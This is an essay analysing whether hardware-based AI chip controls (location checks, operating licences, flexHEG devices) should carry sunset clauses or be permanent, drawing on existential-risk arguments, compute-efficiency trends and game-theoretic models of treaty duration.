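# Should AI Chip Controls Be Temporary or Permanent?

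## What a temporary chip control would be

AI chips are processors that specialise in the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres and use them to train new AI models and run existing ones. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Researchers and legislators have since proposed building controls into the chips, so that a government or an international body could check where a chip is or limit what its owner does with it. Such a feature, whether inside the chip or attached to it, is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Proponents of these mechanisms have written a good deal about how to start the controls but much less about whether to end them.

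### Why chips, and what would go into them

Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. Data, algorithms and trained models can be sent abroad over the internet, whereas a chip has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power useful to regulators. Outsiders can detect large training runs, because these need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Regulators can measure computing power in standard units. And a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production, with only one company at some steps. Regulators would also need to control only a small share of chips, since the paper estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 made in 2022 was a high-end data-centre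 AI chip.

Ordinary export controls work at the border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the American rules assume someone can check who uses a chip after it is sold, but provide no way to do so. Smugglers have exploited this gap, and *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, treats the diversion of AI chips to unauthorised countries, including China, as beyond dispute. A control built into the chip would stay with it after export. The underlying technology is already in use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that iPhone hardware blocks unauthorised applications and that Google uses on-chip features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

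Most of the debate concerns three designs. The simplest is location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the method can usually identify the country a chip is in but not the building. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. CSET is more cautious. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost", sees serious gaps in what the checks can catch, and wants physical inspections to follow up on the leads they produce.

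An operating licence goes further, because it can stop the chip. The chip needs a valid digital key to run. Each key expires, and the manufacturer or a regulator decides whether to issue the next one. CNAS compares this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant in which the licence covers a fixed number of calculations. Once the chip has used them, it shuts down or slows sharply until an authority grants more.

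The most ambitious design is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a security processor. Everything going in or out of the AI chip passes through the security processor, which can verify claims about the chip's use, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. It can also enforce a set of rules on the device, called the ruleset, which whoever holds the right signing keys can update later.

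Some of these designs are closer to ready than others. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as reliable counting of a chip's calculations, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips have it. On that estimate, a five-year limit starting the day a law passes would run out before on-chip counting was in wide use.

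### Four things that can expire

Suppose a country passes a law with no end date that lets its trade ministry require security features on exported AI chips. In January 2027 the ministry uses it to issue a rule that, for the next five years, every exported chip must answer a location check once a week. Chip makers add the firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and a secret identity key to each chip. A non-profit wins the contract to run the servers. In January 2032 the rule expires and the checks stop.

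| Layer | In the example | After January 2032 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law that empowers the ministry | Still in force | Repeal, or an end date in the law |
| Specific rule | Weekly location checks | Over | Its own end date, or earlier revocation |
| Technical capability | The firmware and identity key in each chip | Still in the chips | Removal of the feature, or scrapping of the chip |
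| Operating body | The non-profit, with its servers, staff and records | Still open | Closure, or loss of its contract |

The ministry could issue a new rule the next morning, and it would cost far less than the old one did because the chips and servers are already in place. If an official had called the scheme temporary, that would have been true of the rule but not of the other three rows in the table.

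Some people favour building a lasting capability into chips and adding rules only when a threat emerges. CNAS recommends getting security features into the most powerful chips early and adds that they "need not be used immediately". This policy is coherent, but buyers would learn little about what a chip can do from hearing that no rule is currently in force.

The operating body can be hard to avoid. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the flexHEG idea, suggested that chip registries and human inspections might not be needed. A year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early devices would need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

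The order in which the layers end also matters. If the non-profit in the example closed early, nobody would send the weekly messages, and the chips would keep working as before. But if the chips ran on operating licences instead, they would all stop working because nobody would issue the next key.

### Kinds of time limit

Lawyers and treaty drafters have several ways to limit a control in time, and they are easy to confuse.

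- A *sunset clause* ends a law, rule or agreement on a set date unless somebody renews it. The five-year rule in the example has one; the law behind it does not.
- A *nominal sunset* reads exactly the same on paper, but its authors expect renewal as a matter of course. Since the difference lies in their expectations, outsiders may not be able to spot it until a few renewals have gone by.
- A *review clause* obliges somebody to reassess the control at set times, and the control continues if they decide nothing. Sastry and colleagues ask for this, at least once a year, because technical thresholds go out of date in both directions: some become too loose and others needlessly strict.
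- A *condition-based end* depends on an event, such as a finding by an expert council that developers can proceed safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates conditions that merely relax a limit from conditions that terminate the agreement, and describes an awkward trade-off. Everyone can verify that a date has arrived, but the date tells them nothing about the danger. Progress in safety research tells them more, and they may never agree on whether it has happened.
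- A *right of withdrawal* lets one party leave, usually after giving notice, without ending the agreement for everybody else. States write such rights into treaties. The owner of an exported chip would normally have nothing comparable.

An *off-ramp* is a stated, reachable way for a control to end or loosen. A *standing authority* has no end date and lasts until somebody repeals it. Some exits need no exit clause. Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave even a flexHEG agreement by producing chips without the device.

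The *default on expiry* is what happens to a control if nobody acts by the deadline. The control can lift, stay or tighten. People usually regain a freedom when a law with a sunset clause expires, but expiry in a chip can take one away. An expired licence disables the chip, and a flexHEG device whose ruleset has expired may lock itself or fall back on stricter rules. A chip owner therefore can't know from an expiry date alone whether the restrictions will loosen or tighten.

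### The case for permanence and the case for a way out

The case for openly permanent authority begins with the danger of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for governments to halt work towards it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. That aim doesn't imply an end date, and setting one anyway could do harm. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing to surge ahead, and that a fixed renewal date lets everyone with money at stake plan their lobbying. A government that let a control lapse might also be unable to restore it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the spread of hardware and better algorithms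 could make restraint impossible, possibly without anyone noticing when it happened.

If all this is right, officials will renew any control that works, and they know it when they set the end date. It would be more honest to say so and to give people the protections that suit a lasting power. Sastry and colleagues list some candidates, including judicial review, internal inspectors general and public reports on the regulator's actions, though they do not argue for permanence. People who expect a control to end in five years have little reason to push for these protections.

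The case for temporary controls starts with the need to get people to agree to them. A chip control gives someone power over machines that belong to others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is sympathetic to the technology, but accepts that a global regime of such controls would have "significant potential for abuse". No one knows how dangerous AI will look in ten years, either. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than in other fields, and so to prefer agreements with a plausible way out; a state that has given up too much control over its own affairs becomes more likely to cheat.

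Controls can also outlive their usefulness. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms and a grey market in chips is growing faster than the means of containing it. A permanent authority might keep burdening honest owners for years after it stopped restraining anyone dangerous. With an end date, supporters would have to show that the authority still works in order to renew it.

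Much of this disagreement is about which side has to win the next vote. A control with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it, while one under a standing authority continues until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. The two camps could still agree on a good deal, such as annual reviews or a permanent law with short-lived rules under it. "Temporary" and "permanent" are therefore not really opposites unless people specify whether they mean the law or the rules.

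### Who has to agree, and to what

States, firms and chip owners would all have to live with these controls, and they want different things from a time limit.

A state that signs an agreement mainly wants proof that its rivals are complying, and a way out if they are not. A state that only imports chips has a more basic worry, that a foreign government will be able to switch them off. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that American policymakers would be outraged if another country tried to put such measures into products that Americans use.

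Chip firms worry about costs and foreign sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require security features on exported AI chips, would preserve global trust in US technology. An end date offers a chip maker fairly little reassurance, because by the time it arrives the firm has already paid to redesign the product. CNAS suggests that the government instead promise firms access to export markets, for example by not extending controls to new countries, if they build in the features it specifies.

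Chip owners, including cloud companies, universities and foreign data centres, want the machines they paid for to keep working. A time limit matters to them only in relation to the life of the chip. An owner that replaces its chips every five years will experience a five-year rule as permanent, and will probably care more about what happens by default when the rule expires than about the expiry date.

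The dispute involves four separate questions. How long will the risk last? Do time limits make states, firms and owners more willing to accept controls? Do time limits end controls in practice, or does renewal become routine? Does calling controls "temporary" mislead the people who must agree to them? Even if the risk lasts fifty years, five-year rules could be sensible if each renewal forced officials to correct mistakes. Time limits might also win many signatures but never end a control. That would be the most troubling outcome for honesty, because people would have signed partly out of a misunderstanding.

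### How far researchers have studied duration

Most research on chip governance mentions duration only in passing. Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement "has received little attention", because early authors concentrated on the restrictions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how authorities can halt running AI systems, finds that current provisions for stopping AI "almost entirely neglect" a structured way of restarting it.

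Authors who write about time are often not discussing how long chip controls should last. Aarne and Petrie consider how long a flexHEG ruleset should last before the next update, not how long anyone should hold the power to write rulesets. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development while computing power keeps growing. In the main example, 18.9 months is the longest they could sustain it, not a recommendation for when to end it. Ansari is concerned that governments have less and less time left to get mechanisms installed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes sunset clauses, but for the decision-making authority of AI systems rather than for chip controls.

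Finke comes closest. The paper compares a fixed time limit, several kinds of condition, a right of withdrawal and no end at all, then recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. But it studies a cap on the computation used to train a model, and it assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so its main scenario leaves out built-in enforcement, the feature that makes hardware controls unusual. Evidence on how end dates work in practice has to come from arms treaties, security laws and export rules, where officials have been setting and extending such dates for decades.

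## How long AI risk lasts and how long chips can help manage it

The case for permanent chip controls depends on the danger from AI lasting a long time and on chip controls continuing to work against it. Supporters of permanence discuss the second condition less often.

### Dangers that build up and dangers people face once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between two kinds of risk, which is relevant to how long a control should last. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as that condition continues. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses asteroids as an example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another,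 as when a patient has a dangerous operation. People have a reason to escape a state risk quickly, but they have no general reason to hurry or delay a step risk. Delaying a step risk makes sense only if it improves the preparation.

The same entry calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk. If that is right, governments need chip controls only until developers have built superintelligence safely. But some AI risks look ongoing. If any competent criminal group could use AI to attack power grids, for example, the risk would recur every year until grids became hard to attack or criminals lost access to the AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between a sudden, decisive catastrophe and one that builds up gradually. No single event would mark the end of a gradual danger, so it would not be obvious when to lift a control aimed at it.

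Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) model this distinction mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. δ is the annual risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends human civilisation, and X is the sum of δ over all future time. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. In the state-risk version, δ depends on how advanced technology is. If technology stopped at a level where δ was 1%, humanity would have a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and no chance of surviving forever. A chip control that permanently froze AI at a dangerous level would therefore end in catastrophe, unless people used the time to reduce δ.

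In the transition version, the annual risk δ depends on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves the time it takes to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk and doubles the total. Slowing AI down with chip controls therefore helps only if annual risk rises more than proportionally with speed, or if something else improves in the meantime. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety policy improves each year however fast technology advances, so slower progress can turn certain catastrophe into some chance of survival. Their overall conclusion still favors faster progress, because richer societies would choose to spend more on safety. That result assumes optimal regulation, which is a strong assumption to make about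 chip controls.

Bostrom's views on timing depend on whose interests count. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the 2014 book, reports that he thought the risks of waiting were low compared with the risk of the transition to AI itself (the "step risk"), and so doubted that fast hardware progress was desirable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AI with general human-level abilities and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The paper also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A chip control based on this advice would have to be built into the hardware years in advance but would restrict owners only during the brief pause.

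### Will the danger pass?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that technological danger could last indefinitely. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and confiscating all the glass would have been nearly impossible.

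Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. A vulnerability can close if someone develops an affordable protection. If no protection is possible and humanity keeps the dangerous technology, the world becomes permanently vulnerable.

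Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it is not enough to justify permanent chip controls. Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance of everyone if individuals could cause mass destruction. Chip controls would be a small part of that and would help only against technologies that need a lot of chips.

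Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that the danger is high but does not expect it to stay high. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, counting both human extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential. He calls the situation "unsustainable" in a passage of the book reproduced in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*. He argues that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he compared the period to a narrow ledge people must walk along, rather than a cliff they can back away from.

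This view supports temporary controls less than it first seems to. Ord's dangerous period could last for centuries, so it doesn't justify a five-year limit. The safe period after it, which Ord calls existential security, might need permanent institutions, because somebody would presumably have to keep the risk low. The forum post *what is existential security* explains that the annual risk would have to keep falling or remain extremely low, since even a small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Ord also told Fitch that institutions designed never to fail might "protectively overreach" without anyone realising, which is a reason to review them regularly even if they are permanent.

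David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* questions whether the risk will fall at all. It challenges the claim that reducing existential risk now has astronomical value, using a simple model to show what the claim requires. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. The claim therefore holds only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero.

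Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall in risk weak. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, but future technology will be more powerful still. Ord and others hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. In an earlier economic model by Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, when the main worries are about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases, and that the model assumes societies divide their resources optimally. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version, the risk comes from technology, which answers the first objection but not the second.

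Thorstad's paper shows that nobody has a good basis for naming a year by which the danger will be over, so anyone who proposes a five-year limit on a chip control needs a different justification, such as forcing officials to review the control or persuading people to accept it. The paper does not show that the risk is both high and permanent. It leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that can manage the risks.

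### The same capability with fewer chips

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because each bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, except that the number of chips needed for a given task keeps falling.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why a given AI capability becomes cheaper to reach. Hardware improves, and the number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so a model needs fewer calculations to reach the same performance. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The cost of training a model to that accuracy fell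 from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As a result, more people can afford a given capability, which the paper calls the *access effect*. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3, according to an estimate cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

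Suppose that training a model for some dangerous task takes 10,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut the computation required threefold every year. After five years, the same job would need 10,000 ÷ 3⁵, or about 41 chips of the same type running for the same length of time. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the table shows how the result changes with the rate. Its middle column uses the nine-month halving from image recognition, or about 2.5-fold a year.

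| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls twofold a year | 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 625 | 370 |
| 5 | 313 | 98 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Faster chips would reduce these numbers further. Even at the slowest rate, a small company will be able to do within ten years what takes a large data centre today.

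Suppose a rule covers everyone with at least 10,000 chips. Five years later, at the threefold rate, a firm with 50 chips could do the dangerous task without being covered. The regulator could lower the threshold to 41 chips, but it would then be supervising university departments and small businesses. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls at a fixed level of capability to reach individual citizens eventually, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think controls based on relative performance, which would follow the leading developers as they advance, may remain more feasible. Such controls could last a long time, but they would gradually stop covering the capabilities they covered at the start.

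Some dangerous capabilities can be acquired with few chips from the start. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, others can run the model without training it themselves. Parameters also leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta made the model available to researchers on request. Specialised models can also take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons.

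### Why the largest chip owners still matter

Efficiency gains also help the largest chip owners. In the threefold example, an owner that still has 10,000 chips after five years can do what would have taken 2.43 million chips at the start. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. It implies that large chip owners will usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Their spending has widened the gap. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times as much as GPT-3.

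A government that supervises the largest chip owners can therefore learn what many others will be able to do a few years later, and use those years to prepare. Chip controls can serve this purpose for longer than they can keep a capability out of everyone's hands. But Pilz and colleagues claim only that oversight of large owners addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

A performance ceiling could end this usefulness. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. If a dangerous capability levelled off in the same way, small developers would catch up, and watching the large ones would give little warning.

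AI that nobody can control is a harder case. If the leading companies discovered that their next model would be uncontrollable and stopped, the access effect would continue. Each year more developers would become able to build the same model, so the pause would get harder to enforce the longer it had to last. Pilz and colleagues think that a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and that even this might not be enough. This complicates the argument that controls should be permanent because the danger is permanent. It also complicates the argument for a short control, since safety research might need more time than the control can provide.

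In its argument against chips as a permanent chokepoint, Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals by using memory better and training on synthetic data. DeepSeek is good evidence for the access effect but weaker evidence that export controls failed, because the company might have gone further with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limited Chinese firms' computing power. Chatham House also cites the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Huawei developed despite controls on 5G technology, but this is little evidence about training AI.

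Chatham House recommends adding other layers to chip controls rather than abandoning them. These include restrictions on what people can ask a model to do and at what scale, and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. Evading all of the layers would be much harder than evading one or two. A government that took this advice might keep the layered system for decades but drop chip controls once they stopped contributing much.

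### Adaptation as a reason to stop

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, the time before it spreads is useful mainly for making people harder to harm. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the expected damage from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They sort adaptation measures by when they interrupt the harm. To protect a power grid against terrorists with AI, for example, governments could agree to track down and prosecute attackers (avoidance). Software companies could use AI to find and fix security flaws before anyone exploits them (defence). Hospitals could install backup power so that a successful attack kills fewer people (remedy).

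A government can use a temporary control to give society time to adapt. For example, it could restrict a capability while utilities repaired their systems, then lift the restriction when they had finished. Large chip owners will usually have the strongest models, so they could help by using them to find flaws before weaker models do.

The repairs have to be finished before the access effect makes the control ineffective, whatever end date the law sets. In the threefold example, a regulator would have about two years before the number of chips needed fell from 10,000 to 1,000, and about four before it fell to 100. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

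In some fields, adaptation may never be good enough. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Governments could still monitor the physical materials an attacker would need, by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls might have to be permanent, but they would not apply to chips.

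### Which conditions would justify an end, and could anyone observe them?

The easiest condition to observe for ending a chip control is that it no longer works against a particular capability. Researchers can train a model to the same standard every year and record how much computation it took. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish such figures. In 2022, Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Once the computation required falls below what a regulator can realistically supervise, restricting chip owners has little point. But the control would then be ending because it had failed, and the danger might be at its worst.

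A better reason to end a control is that defences are ready. Inspectors can check much of this for a specific threat by testing whether AI systems can still break into a copy of a power company's network and whether hospitals can run without the grid. It is much harder to judge whether society as a whole could cope with more advanced AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to measure this resilience through underlying capacities that assessors cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. The choice of indicators depends on theories about how AI might cause a shock. Competent assessors might also disagree about what a resilient society looks like, because there is a tension between preserving an existing system and transforming it. A few years without apparent harm would not settle the question either. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in causing harm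 is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than with smoking or climate change.

Early warning from large chip owners would lose its value if their models stopped outperforming everyone else's. Testers could measure the gap in performance, but they might not know for several years whether the leading models had reached a limit or were only improving more slowly for a while.

For a step risk, the natural condition for ending a control is that developers have made the transition to superintelligence safely, or can show in advance that they will. People would probably notice that superintelligence had arrived. Showing in advance that it would be safe is harder, because there are no earlier cases to learn from. Ord told Fitch that precisely estimating a probability of around one in a hundred might take at least a thousand trials, and that with existential risks humanity cannot allow even one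 failure. Officials would have to rely on expert arguments about whether the next step was safe. A control that continued until the experts agreed could easily last for decades, and chip owners should know that before they accept it.

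## Formal models of time limits in agreements and laws

Governments may have to decide how long to commit to AI chip controls without knowing how long the risk from AI will last. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have modelled similar choices for decades, mostly for trade deals, commodity agreements and tax laws. Their models show why two parties may disagree so strongly about including a time limit that each refuses to sign the other's version.

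### When a way out makes a deal worth signing

Suppose a rival offers a state a binding ten-year agreement on chip controls. The state thinks there is a 60% chance that the agreement will be worth +1 a year to it, in arbitrary units, and a 40% chance that it will be worth −2 a year, perhaps because the rival turns out to be better at evading inspections. Staying out is worth 0. On average the agreement is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 a year, or −2 over ten years, so the state refuses.

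Now suppose that the state will learn after two years whether the agreement is good for it, and can then leave. It expects to lose 0.4 over those two years. It will stay for the other eight only if the agreement is good for it, which adds 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The total is +4.4, so the state joins. The option to leave is the only change to the terms, and the state joins because of it, even though it will probably never use it.

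This works only if the state learns quickly enough. If the truth takes T years to emerge, the agreement is worth 6 − 0.8T, which is negative when T exceeds 7.5. A state that expected to learn nothing in the first two years would not join an agreement with an exit at that point, because it would expect to lose 0.4 and then leave.

The rival may have the opposite problem. Suppose it gains 1 a year while the agreement lasts, but has to spend 7 at the start on redesigning chips and setting up inspections. A binding ten-year agreement would earn it 3. If the state can leave, the rival is sure of two years and has a 60% chance of eight more, an average of 6.8 years, so it expects to lose 0.2 and refuses. The two could still reach a deal if the state, which stands to gain 4.4, paid some of the start-up costs.

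### Trial periods before a lasting commitment

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide its gains and find out by living under it. In the simplest version, two states choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. The model subtracts from the states' payoffs when they renegotiate or break an agreement. Both states are risk-averse, so they would accept a somewhat lower average result to avoid a very bad one.

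Two states might renegotiate an agreement to reduce their risk. Suppose the agreement produces 10 units of benefit per period. One state will get 9 and the other 1, but neither knows which, so each expects 5. Under a single two-period agreement, a state ends up with either 18 or 2. If the states return to an even split after the first period, it ends up with either 14 or 6. The average is 10 in both cases, but renegotiation removes much of the risk.

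In the model, renegotiation is more valuable when states are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided. It is less valuable when there is more noise, meaning other events that also affect the results, because the states cannot tell what the agreement itself has done. Chip controls would involve a lot of both. A state whose AI companies fell behind after it accepted controls might not know whether the cause was the controls, a shortage of electricity or a rival's better algorithms. Koremenos's argument for a short first term is therefore weaker for chips than the uncertainty alone would suggest, unless inspectors collect the data needed to separate these causes.

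The full version of the model, which has no final period, supports temporary controls less than it might appear to. States choose between no agreement, an indefinite agreement, and a finite agreement followed by an indefinite one. The time limit is a trial period before a lasting commitment, as Koremenos argues, using the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the main case. A trial makes sense if there is one big uncertainty that experience gradually resolves. If every new generation of AI models brought new uncertainty, a single trial would not be enough.

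The theory has some statistical support. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested it on a random sample of agreements and found that states use finite terms more when uncertainty is high and less when such terms are burdensome. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. About 60% of them dealt with highly uncertain matters, and more than half of the sample had a finite term. These samples contain only agreements that states concluded, so they can't show directly how many deals failed because one side insisted on permanence.

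A time limit may have made the 1962 International Coffee Agreement possible. The agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted flexibility. Koremenos argues that an agreement without an end date could not have settled this dispute, and that the United States probably would not have joined one. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation lasted about 25 years, so the time limits didn't end the controls quickly, but they let growing producers obtain better terms. A country with a young chip industry would probably want that opportunity too.

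Koremenos also warns against treating a treaty's long duration as a sign of serious commitment. States may accept an indefinite treaty because it is vague and requires little of them. The coffee agreements arguably required a bigger change in American behaviour than the indefinite convention against racial discrimination did.

Learning can also end an agreement that is worth keeping. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model a deal that favours one party, although neither knows at first which one. Either can end it at any time. They find that such agreements can last too long or end too soon. In the chip example, suppose the state is losing 2 a year while the rival gains 3. If the state leaves, their combined loss is 1 a year. Both would do better if the rival paid the state 2.5 a year to stay, so an exit right is more useful when it comes with a duty to renegotiate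 first.

Bowen and colleagues also find that vaguer terms make an agreement last longer, because the parties take longer to discover who is losing. Vagueness would be an awkward way to stabilise a chip agreement, since people can't properly consent to terms that its drafters deliberately left unclear.

### Paying for a temporary break

Some governments need to suspend an obligation temporarily rather than leave an agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country do this without breaking the agreement. Under the American version, the president can protect an injured industry from imports for up to five years, with a possible three-year extension.

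In the model, two countries trade with each other, and the political pressure on each government to protect its industries changes unpredictably. B is what a government would gain by breaking the rules in the current period, and k is the penalty for using the escape clause. K is the value of k at which a government would be indifferent between accepting the penalty and abandoning the agreement for good.

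Suppose K is 10 and the countries have set k at 4. When B is 2, the government keeps to the rules, because the penalty for using the escape clause would exceed the benefit. When B is 7, the government accepts the penalty, protects its industry temporarily and then returns to the agreement. If k were only 0.5, governments would use the clause constantly and the agreement would achieve little. If k were 12, a government facing a B of 15 would lose less by leaving the agreement permanently.

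The countries bargain over the penalty k before they start trading, and Rosendorff and Milner show that they will choose a moderate one. No outside authority has to collect it, because a country accepts the penalty publicly to preserve its reputation. An international body only has to confirm that it has done so. The United States handled 92 cases under its main escape clause between 1975 and 1990. Firms there filed 77 petitions under the antidumping rules, an easier way to get protection, between 1994 and 1999. The higher rate of antidumping petitions fits the theory, though the periods differ and Rosendorff and Milner did not attempt a systematic test.

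Rosendorff and Milner also explain why permanence can make an agreement harder to reach. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that states bargain harder when they expect cooperation to last, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. For example, an argument over how much computing power each country may use would matter much more if the answer could never change. An escape clause or an end date lowers the stakes. Rosendorff and Milner think end dates are more burdensome than escape clauses, because they reopen the whole bargain, and therefore less common. But Koremenos's sample suggests that end dates are very common, at least outside ordinary trade deals.

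Escape clauses would be riskier for chips than for trade. A government can raise a tariff for three years and then lower it again, but a state that suspended chip controls for a year could train a powerful model and keep it after paying the penalty. If the model gave the state a decisive lead over its rivals, the state might not care about the penalty. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as SALT, have no escape clause. A chip agreement might still allow narrow suspensions, such as for a data centre that handles emergency services, as long as nobody could use them to train new models.

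Rosendorff and Milner claim that escape clauses produce deeper cooperation. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economics working paper, finds that the possibility of exit makes it optimal for countries to cooperate less. These results are compatible, because a country that uses an escape clause accepts a penalty and later resumes compliance, whereas the working paper is about countries that renege. Negotiators who want deep cooperation on chips should therefore allow small, reversible exceptions more readily than complete exit.

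### How a known end date can weaken an agreement

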